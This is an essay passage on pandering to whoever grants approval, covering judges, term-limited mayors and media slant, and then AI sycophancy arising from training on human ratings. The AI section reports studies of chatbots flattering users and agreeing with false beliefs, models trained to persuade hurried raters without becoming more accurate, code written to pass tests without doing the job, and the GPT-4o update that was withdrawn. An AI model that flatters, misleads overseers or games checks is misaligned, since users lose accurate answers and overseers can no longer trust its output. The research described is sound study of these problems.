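American federal judges hold office for life, and the Senate has removed only eight of them in more than two centuries. But a judge on an appeals court may hope to reach the Supreme Court, and the president decides whom to nominate. In *Courting the President* (2016), Ryan Black and Ryan Owens compared judges who were serious contenders for the Supreme Court with those who weren't, during vacancies on the Court and at other times.

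During a vacancy, contenders were more likely to vote as the president would have liked and to side with the federal government in its cases. They also wrote more dissents, which may have helped them get noticed. Other judges' behavior didn't change. A president might put judges on his list because of their recent rulings, which would partly reverse cause and effect. But vacancies mostly arise when a justice dies or retires, and contenders have no control over that.

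Life tenure protects judges from punishment, but it does less to stop them from trying to please whoever could promote them. One remedy would be to bar appeals judges from promotion, but this would exclude the people with the most relevant experience from the Supreme Court.

### Mayors in their last term

Brazil limits its mayors to two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors can't immediately run again. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. In a 2011 study using audits of 476 municipalities, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who couldn't.

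The lottery prevented officials from choosing which places to audit, but it didn't determine which mayors were in their second term. Those mayors had more experience, which might have made them better at stealing. Voters had also chosen them twice, which should have made them more honest on average. Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who later won reelection and were presumably similar, and still found less corruption among the first-term mayors, who had another election ahead.

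The difference was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This suggests that other checks can partly replace elections, so they matter more for officials who can't be voted out.

Term limits also remove people whom voters have reason to keep. In a 2011 study of American governors, James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separated this effect from the weaker incentives of governors who cannot run again, by comparing states that allowed one term with states that allowed two. Among governors in the same term, the states of those who could run again had faster economic growth, lower taxes and lower borrowing costs. Among governors with the same eligibility for reelection, those in a later term did better than those in their first, either because voters had kept the abler governors or because governors had learned on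 the job.

### Partial insulation

Most arrangements are designed to keep some of the benefits of approval. A long term is a common choice, but how much it protects an official depends on how hard it is to remove her. Suppose a governor values each further year in office half as much as voting the way she thinks right in one important decision, and her discount factor is 0.9. With 12 years left, the remaining years are worth about 3.2 such votes to her, so she will conform if voting her mind raises her chance of dismissal by more than about 31 percentage points. With two years left, the remaining years are worth less than one vote, and she will vote her mind even if she is certain to be dismissed. A long term without protection from dismissal therefore gives the person who can fire her a stronger threat than a short one does.

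A single term that can't be renewed removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't serve again. Like term-limited Brazilian mayors, they have no further term to win, but those who leave in their fifties may want another job, perhaps at a bank, and could be tempted to please future employers.

Staggered terms protect a board more than its individual members. One of the Fed's seven seats comes up every two years, so a president can normally fill two in four years and four in eight. Early departures and dismissals let a president fill more, which is why Powell's decision to stay matters. The Federal Trade Commission also had staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three of its five members could belong to one party. The National Law Review notes that after the 2025 firings it had two members,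 both from the president's party. The rule limits how many seats one party can hold but doesn't require the president to fill the others.

Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that a government should be able to overrule its central bank, but should face some penalty for doing so. The bank would then make ordinary decisions alone and give way in a severe crisis, when its dislike of inflation would do the most harm. Similarly, British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must do so openly, and it didn't use the power in the law's first 25 years.

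Evidence about term length comes from legislatures that assigned terms by lot. When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, some members of its lower house drew two-year terms and others four-year terms. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that those with longer terms worked harder, probably because they had time to benefit from their efforts. Rocío Titiunik found in 2016 that American state senators who drew two-year terms missed more votes and introduced fewer bills than colleagues with four-year terms, and weren't clearly more responsive to their constituents. Both groups could still run again, so these results support longer terms but don't show what happens when re-election is removed altogether.

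## Media slant toward audience beliefs

A newspaper publisher has to satisfy readers continually because they can stop buying or reading the paper whenever they like. This makes the audience a principal and the publisher its agent. Readers can seldom check a report themselves, so their approval depends partly on how well it fits what they already believe.

*Slant* is a choice of facts or words that moves a report toward one side of a question. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two newspaper reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, both free of false statements. One has the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives only the new rate and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other has the headline "Turnaround in Sight", mentions only the small increase and quotes a strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares.

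Economists have two main explanations for why readers buy newspapers that agree with them. Readers may enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, or they may want the truth and think a newspaper that agrees with them is more likely to be right. In either case conservatives will tend to buy conservative newspapers, so sales figures alone can't show which explanation is correct. It matters which one is correct because competition affects the news differently under each.

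### Readers who enjoy agreement

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a publisher learns a figure d and prints n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who believes the figure is b loses φ(n − b)² from reading news that conflicts with his belief. He also loses χs² from the slant itself, because working out what really happened takes effort. The publisher pleases him most by making the total loss as small as possible. A little more slant adds to one loss at the rate 2χs and reduces the other at the rate 2φ(b − d − s). The two rates are equal when

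s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ).

Suppose readers believe that the economy is growing by 4 percent, the data show no growth, χ is 1 and φ is 3. The best slant is 3, so the paper reports growth of 3 percent. The reader's total loss is 12, with 9 from the slant and 3 from the remaining disagreement. The loss would be 48 if the paper reported no growth and 16 if it reported 4 percent.

Readers without strong leanings get slanted news too. If they expect no growth and the data show 4 percent, the same formula gives a report of 1 percent growth, because they would rather not change their minds.

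A second publisher doesn't improve accuracy if all readers share the same belief. A publisher that printed the unslanted figure would have to charge 36 less than a rival that reported 3 percent, to make up for the reader's extra loss. Competition has already pushed the rival's price down to cost, so the honest publisher would lose money. Both publishers therefore print the same slanted report, and readers gain only a lower price.

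Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from a 4 percent fall to 4 percent growth, and the data show no change. A single publisher who wants to sell to everyone slants toward the middle and reports no change. If two publishers compete, one slants toward a 6 percent fall and the other toward 6 percent growth, each 1.5 times as far from zero as the most extreme readers' beliefs. The first reports a 4.5 percent fall and the second reports 4.5 percent growth.

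The two papers move so far apart because similar papers have to compete on price for the readers in the middle. Each publisher loses some of those readers by moving away from his rival, but both can then charge more. Even the most optimistic reader gets more slant than he wants. His loss is 21, compared with 12 from the paper that would suit him best. A single owner of both papers would have no rival to move away from, and wouldn't slant them beyond his readers' own beliefs. The papers would also stay closer together if readers didn't value news enough to keep buying.

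Someone who reads both papers may still learn the truth. Suppose there are ten relevant facts, five encouraging and five discouraging. The optimistic paper prints the five encouraging facts and one discouraging one, and the pessimistic paper prints the five discouraging facts and one encouraging one. Someone who reads both learns all ten. If every reader were an optimist, both papers might leave out the same four facts, and reading the second would add nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does. But only people who read both sides benefit, and only if publishers slant the news by omitting facts, not by inventing them.

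### Readers who want the truth

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed the other explanation in 2006. In their model, readers care only about accuracy but can't be sure which outlets are good. Suppose half of all outlets always find out the truth and the rest are right 60 percent of the time. An outlet then reports that a minister took a bribe. A reader who already thought the minister was 80 percent likely to be guilty gives the outlet a 59 percent chance of being a good one. A reader who thought he was 20 percent likely to be guilty gives it a 31 percent chance.

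Both readers judge the outlet by the only evidence available, as voters do when they doubt an official's competence, and not by whether its news is pleasant. An editor who is unsure of her facts therefore has a reason to slant her report toward what her audience expects. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that this slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

If a court later settles the question, the two readers agree about the outlet's quality. Both put the chance that the outlet is good at 63 percent if it correctly reported a bribe, and at zero if it wrongly cleared the minister. A competing outlet can have some of the same effect by publishing evidence that a rival's story was wrong.

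| | If readers enjoy agreement | If readers want accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Why an agreeable report sells | It is more pleasant to read | It looks more likely to be right |
| Effect of a competing outlet | Same slant at a lower price, or more slant if readers are divided | Less slant, if the rival is independent and can expose errors |
| Effect of learning the truth soon afterwards | Little, unless readers change their beliefs | Less slant |

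If readers want accuracy, weather forecasts and sports results should have little slant, because everyone soon learns the truth. Reports about a distant war or the long-run effects of a tax cut should have more. But that pattern wouldn't prove the theory, since people also tend to have weaker feelings about the weather.

### What American newspapers print

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the slant of American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of politicians. In congressional speeches in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers found 1,000 phrases that helped identify a speaker's party and counted them in newspapers' coverage, leaving out opinion pieces where they could. The resulting score shows whether a paper sounded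 more like a Republican or a Democrat, but not how far it was from unbiased reporting.

Circulation figures for 290 newspapers showed that readers prefer like-minded news. Within a single market, papers that sounded Republican sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with sales) if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. This estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could be close to zero. The average paper's actual slant was close to the most profitable one.

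In 429 newspapers with a clear local market, readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the variation in slant within a state. Ownership explained about 4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Newspapers with the same owner had similar slants, but mostly because owners tend to buy newspapers in places with similar politics.

Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that measurement error accounts for about 63 percent of the variation in their slant scores. If that is right, readers' politics, which account for a fifth of the total variation, account for roughly half of the rest.

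Newspapers also influence what their readers believe, which could explain part of the match between slant and local politics. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from how often its people attended church between 1972 and 1998, since a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect churchgoing. The relationship with slant was about as strong as before.

These results show that publishers give readers what they want, but not why readers want it. They also can't show the effect of competition, since almost none of the newspapers had a local rival. In a 2014 paper, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied early twentieth-century America, when many towns had several newspapers. They found that publishers used party loyalties to set themselves apart from rivals, so competition increased the range of views on sale. This is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's divided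 market than to rivals correcting one another's errors, though it concerns newspapers' party allegiance, not their accuracy.

### Accuracy or agreement?

To separate the two motives, researchers need readers who already know which facts a newspaper has left out. Chopra, Haaland and Roth did this in *The Demand for News* (2024) with about 5,000 Americans who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020.

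In one experiment, participants learned of the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Half of them then heard about a *Boston Herald* article that mentioned only the lost jobs, and half about a *Herald* article that mentioned both figures. Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of *Herald* articles on economic policy. A second experiment used the paper's coverage of a Republican healthcare plan, and this time the one-sided article left out the fact that favored Republicans.

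Both Biden and Trump voters who heard about the incomplete, one-sided article expected the newsletter to be less accurate, whichever side the article favored. If they had cared only about accuracy, they should all have become less likely to sign up, but they should have become more likely to sign up after an omission that suited their side if they had cared only about agreement.

The table shows, in percentage points, how hearing about the one-sided article changed the share of participants who signed up. Typically, a little under one in five of those who heard about the balanced article signed up.

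| | Article left out the fact that favored Democrats | Article left out the fact that favored Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 | −5.2 |
| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6 |

Both groups punished an omission that hurt their own side. When the omission helped their side, the changes (+0.5 and −2.6) were small enough to be due to chance. Chopra and colleagues conclude that readers care about both accuracy and agreement, and their model gives the two motives about equal weight.

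The result on friendly omissions is less certain than it looks. The data are consistent with a fall of as much as 6 points among Biden voters, so some readers may have disliked bias from their own side too. Few participants had read the *Herald*, and they might be more or less forgiving of a paper they had trusted for years. Some might also think a like-minded editor better judges which facts matter. Hardly anyone gave this reason when asked, but people may not know their own motives or may prefer to give flattering ones.

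Leaving out a fact that one side found unwelcome did not clearly win the newsletter more support from that side, and it drove away readers on the other. A publisher who sells to both sides therefore has good reason to print both facts. If nearly all his readers are on one side, he has little to lose by leaving out the fact they dislike.

### Fear of losing viewers

Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu found in 2017 that cable news viewers prefer channels that share their views. They also estimated how watching Fox News affects voting, using the fact that people tend to watch a channel more when it has a low number on the dial. Cable companies had given Fox different numbers in different places, for reasons that seemed unrelated to local politics. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox a week, among people who watched more because of its position, raised the Republican share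 of the vote by 0.3 percentage points.

Over years, a channel can therefore strengthen the beliefs that its viewers later want it to confirm, whereas Prendergast's yes-man leans toward what his boss already thinks.

Viewers cannot tell from a broadcast alone whether the people who made it believed it. Dominion Voting Systems' defamation case against Fox is unusual because it made private messages public. On election night in 2020, Fox was the first network to project that Biden would win Arizona. The projection was correct but infuriated many viewers, and some turned to Newsmax, a smaller channel friendlier to Trump. In the following weeks, guests and some hosts on Fox claimed or suggested that Dominion's voting machines had helped steal the election.

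Court filings released in 2023 showed that prominent people at Fox didn't believe the claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The host Tucker Carlson wrote that Sidney Powell, a lawyer who promoted the claims, was lying. He added, "Our viewers are good people and they believe it." When the reporter Jacqui Heinrich publicly corrected a tweet by Trump about Dominion, Carlson told two fellow hosts that she should be fired, because "It's measurably hurting the company." After another journalist checked the claims on air, the chief executive, Suzanne Scott, complained that the audience was furious and that this was bad for business.

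These messages come close to a direct record of pandering, since the people involved had information that contradicted what their audience wanted to hear and discussed what they might lose by saying so. But Dominion's lawyers chose which messages to highlight, and Fox accused them of quoting selectively. Fox also argued that a president's allegations were news whether or not they were true. Not everyone at the channel went along. Carlson himself told viewers that Powell had refused to show him evidence, and many responded angrily. In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, and in April Fox settled for $787.5 million.

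If viewers had cared only about accuracy and believed the official result in Arizona, that result should have raised their opinion of Fox. People who thought the count was rigged could instead take it as another reason to distrust anyone who accepted it. Evidence gives an outlet a reason to be accurate only when its audience trusts the source of that evidence.

The settlement shows that courts can also make falsehood expensive. But Dominion could sue because Fox had broadcast false claims about a particular company, whereas nobody could sue the *Herald* for leaving out half of a budget report.

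### Owners, journalists and governments

Many critics of the press blame slant on the people who produce the news rather than those who buy it. But publishers' reliance on readers' money once helped to reduce the influence of politicians, who funded many American newspapers in the nineteenth century. Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin found that the share of big-city dailies that were independent of any party rose from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920. They credit cheaper production and larger, more competitive markets, in which a publisher could earn more from readers and advertisers than from a party.

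Owners can still influence coverage of issues they care enough about. Gentzkow and Shapiro's small estimate of owners' influence on slant covers all political topics together, and they note that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the 1996 Telecommunications Act covered it more favorably. Their data are from 2005, and owners may behave differently now.

In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain tested the influence of owners by examining local television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group had bought. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these stations covered more national and less local politics, moved to the right and lost a few viewers. An owner who was simply following his audience wouldn't make changes that reduced it, unless they also cut his costs. Sharing national stories among many stations saves money, which could explain the shift away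 from local politics but not so easily the move to the right.

Journalists may also have their own views, but Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt that these often prevail over readers' views. They estimate that reporters' and editors' salaries come to about 10 percent of a typical paper's variable profit, while moving one standard deviation away from readers' tastes costs about 18 percent. A publisher whose staff moved the paper that far would therefore gain by replacing them, unless journalists who wrote what readers wanted had to be paid 180 percent more. Such journalists shouldn't be that scarce, because reporters and editors often move between states for work. The comparison of salaries with lost profit depends on the 18 percent estimate, which is imprecise.

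They also found that stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus matched the politics of readers back home about as closely as the rest of the paper did, even though the reporters who write them live in Washington.

Publishers probably match their readers partly by hiring people who already share their readers' views. A conservative reporter at a conservative paper may sincerely believe everything she writes, so the paper can slant toward its readers' beliefs without anyone on the staff pandering. Similarly, voters who elect a judge who already favors harsh sentences can get them without the judge pandering. The internal Fox messages disclosed in Dominion's lawsuit are striking because the people at Fox did not believe what viewers wanted to hear.

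Governments have stronger tools for slanting news than owners or journalists do. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used them to show that he typically paid a television owner about a hundred times what he paid a politician. In Italy, Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found that news on public television moved to the right after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won power in 2001. Some viewers switched channels in response, which limited the effect. Broadcasters' need for audience approval therefore gives the public some protection against governments, provided viewers have another channel to turn to.

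### Online audiences

Publishers of printed newspapers know how many copies they sold but not which articles people read. Online editors can see how many clicks each story gets. Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim studied a large Indian newspaper and found that editors gave more coverage to stories that had attracted more clicks. Editors can learn about real public interest from clicks, but they also quickly learn which stories their readers would rather not see.

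Online, the reader's choices and the platform's choices are hard to separate. In a 2021 experiment, Roee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal outlets. Many accepted outlets from the other side and visited their websites more often. Reading them made people somewhat less hostile to the opposing party but didn't change their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. Some of the agreement in a person's feed therefore comes from the platform's prediction of what he wants, and the feed understates his willingness to read the other side.

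In 2023, Ronald Robertson and colleagues compared the news that Google Search showed people with the news those people chose to read. The chosen news was more partisan, which suggests that readers themselves preferred partisan news.

Showing people less news from like-minded sources may not change their views much, at least in a few months. During the 2020 election campaign, Meta and a group of academics cut by about a third the content that 23,377 American Facebook users saw from like-minded sources. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that this had no measurable effect on how polarized the users were or whether they believed false claims. The users could still watch the same television channels and talk to the same friends, so the study can't show the effect of a lifetime of like-minded news.

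## AI systems trained on human approval

News editors use clicks to decide which stories to run. Companies that build chatbots go further and use people's ratings to shape the answers themselves. This can cause *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on a large amount of it. Developers train it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a *reward model*, which scores answers. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point higher, about 73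 percent of raters should prefer it. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

### Acting as an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop this method, argued in 2014 that approval could make AI safer. Many researchers worried that a machine pursuing a goal might resist correction if the goal was slightly wrong. Christiano proposed a machine that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

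A machine that made the chess moves its overseer thought were good would play badly if he was a poor player. Christiano accepted that limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An overseer too apathetic to judge carefully would get a machine that worked carelessly, which he would probably notice. Overseers and machines could then improve together in small steps.

How cautiously a machine acts can depend on how its overseer rates its actions. In Christiano's example, the machine thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the machine drives across. If he would rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9, and the machine takes a detour.

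Critics replied that a machine that searches through enough actions will find one that wins approval by fooling the overseer. Christiano proposed to prevent this with an overseer more capable than the process that suggests the actions. Ordinary raters may not meet that standard, and they often judge quickly. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing raters with limited time that its answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

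### When ratings reward agreement

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. In their analysis, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training favors high scores.

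Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this stage the model agrees with him 30 percent of the time. If answers that agree all score half a point higher than corrections, training raises that share to 41 percent when β is 1 and to 76 percent when β is 4. If corrections score half a point higher, training with a β of 4 cuts the share to about 5 percent. The same training can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on what raters prefer.

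Average scores can mislead, however. In another invented case, a model agrees 30 percent of the time. Corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is charming enough to score 3, so corrections score higher on average. If the model writes two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, it agrees only 13 percent of the time. If it writes 100 and keeps the highest-scoring one, it agrees 95 percent of the time, because at least one charming answer will almost certainly turn up.

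Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

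Prendergast's yes-man has to guess what her boss thinks, but a chatbot's user often states his view in the question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward agreement with that view because it feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief and thinks the agreeing answer is correct. Newspaper readers have much the same two reasons for choosing papers that agree with them. If shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect independent raters to produce less sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

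In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three large collections of human ratings. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

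| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement only slightly overall, and often when the user was right. The worst result came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues would predict this, but the collections also differ in who rated the answers and what the raters were asked to judge.

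Using many raters removes some errors, as an evaluation committee does, but it can't remove a preference for agreement that most raters share. Even a politically balanced group could teach a model to agree with both conservatives and liberals.

### Before anyone compares two answers

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. The copies from just before preference training already had at least 92 percent of the models' sycophancy score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

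This is good evidence that preference training doesn't explain all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Tülu 3's preference training, for example, relied mostly on another AI model to choose between answers. In the stage before that, a model learns to imitate answers that somebody considered good, so it could pick up a tendency to agree there too. Large commercial models may also behave differently from small open ones.

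In the same study, rewarding OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 for verifiably correct answers evidently didn't teach either model to disagree with users about matters of opinion. Developers had added a final training stage that rewarded such answers, including mathematical ones, which can be checked automatically. After that stage, OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 94 percent of the time, up from 82 percent, and Tülu 3 went from 92 to 94 percent.

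Automatic scorers have their own failures. A model may learn to write code that passes a test without doing the job, but this is not evidence about human approval, because a test has no opinions. An AI judge that follows written rules is more like a human rater, because the rules can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 attractive qualities, and the rules for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

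The researchers then trained a small model under each set of rules, and under opposite rules for comparison. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for the attractive qualities wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under the opposite rules. After ten steps, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that such rewards can increase wrongful agreement but doesn't measure how often they do.

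### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including starting to use ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

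Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment, so user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own guidelines had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

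OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem after the release. People who enjoy one flattering answer may tire of flattery after a few days. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users like the model.

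### Current models and their users

Sycophancy rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers define the term differently, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) explains. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test in which models gave in to users in 58.2 percent of cases. They gave up a correct answer in only 14.7 percent of cases, and in the other 43.5 percent they moved from a wrong answer to a right one.

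Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the user's claim didn't deserve. They tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3,298 messages designed to invite it. The rate of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent across the models. When the researchers put a paragraph about the user just before the message, the rate rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with a rise of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference.

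This resembles Prendergast's theory, in which reports get worse as the worker learns more about her boss's views. Many chatbots now remember their users, so developers may sometimes need to stop a chatbot from using that memory in its answers. The test used invented users, so it can't show how often real people get such answers.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and trusted it more.

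The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. Sixty-two percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had talked to it moved away from their first leaning, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The people who had talked to the chatbot also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

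The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, mildly flattering one with no adviser. Even a flattering adviser can help by mentioning something the user hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77 percent of its arguments supported the user, and the benefit of consulting it almost disappeared. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

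Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, this version was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for one told to agree with almost anything. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or improved their emails with one of four versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the quality of their emails didn't differ noticeably. A developer who released the version with the best ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

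In Naveed and Fain's two experiments, the two chatbot versions designed to be sycophantic earned no better ratings than the ordinary one. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want ever more flattery. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected. Still, ordinary chatbots may already agree with users about as much as users like.

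### Where the comparison fails

An ambitious official panders to keep her job, but a trained model can pander without any such motive because training makes approved behavior more common. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate human flattery from agreement that emerges from how developers build and train a system. In this respect, a model is more like a reporter whom a newspaper hired because she already shared its readers' views.

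An official in her last term can ignore the voters, but a model that has learned to agree will probably go on agreeing when nobody is rating it, until its developers retrain it or give it new instructions. A model also has no career to protect, so theories in which people pander to build a reputation don't apply well to it. A rater who compares two anonymous answers isn't deciding whether to trust or rehire their author. Prendergast's yes-man and the newspaper that pleases its readers are better comparisons, because they require only a judge who prefers reports close to his own view.

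Researchers can also put the same question to a model twice, with the user leaning a different way each time. They can't do this with a human adviser, because they can't make him forget what he already knows, as Schlesinger knew that Kennedy favored the Bay of Pigs invasion. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably telling them what they want to hear.

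An AI system may reasonably change its answer somewhat in response to a user's opinion, because that opinion can be evidence, as the boss's view of Sunday opening was. *Pander Score* (2026) therefore defines pandering as shifting support for a factual claim toward the user's apparent view by more than any new evidence he has given would justify.

Remedies that are awkward in an office are often easy when training a model. Developers can remove the user's opinion from a question before the model answers it, or show the answer to a rater who hasn't seen that opinion. They can also use raters with different views and have experts recheck a sample of the ratings. The Chinese program that kept evaluators' names secret needed two supervisors who knew each graduate's work, but hundreds of strangers can rate the same answer from a model.

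Developers can also correct the scores. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example where agreement scored half a point too much, the penalty would be half a point. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector missed. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty in 2024, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version.

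Some remedies come from economics. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) draws on the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. People answer a question and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

Developers could also wait to reward an answer until its results are known, which should weaken the incentive to agree, as it does for officials whose voters learn the outcome before they vote. This would work much better for a sales forecast than for advice about a marriage, where the results may take years and nobody records what would have happened otherwise. Waiting is also difficult for a company that updates its models often. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year when it had to withdraw one.

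### Whether stronger training makes it worse

Some researchers think the problem will grow. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that greater capability and more training on preferences can strengthen approval-seeking, and cites tests in which larger models were more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' long-term well-being, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of ratings that reward affirmation. The human evidence also supports this view, since officials who care more about keeping office have more reason to pander. In the experiment with grading rules, the gap likewise kept growing as training continued.

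Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other released models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. Several of the 14 models in the Meta study wrongly agreed with users much less often than others, so companies can evidently limit the problem. They also have some reason to do so if people dislike heavy flattery.

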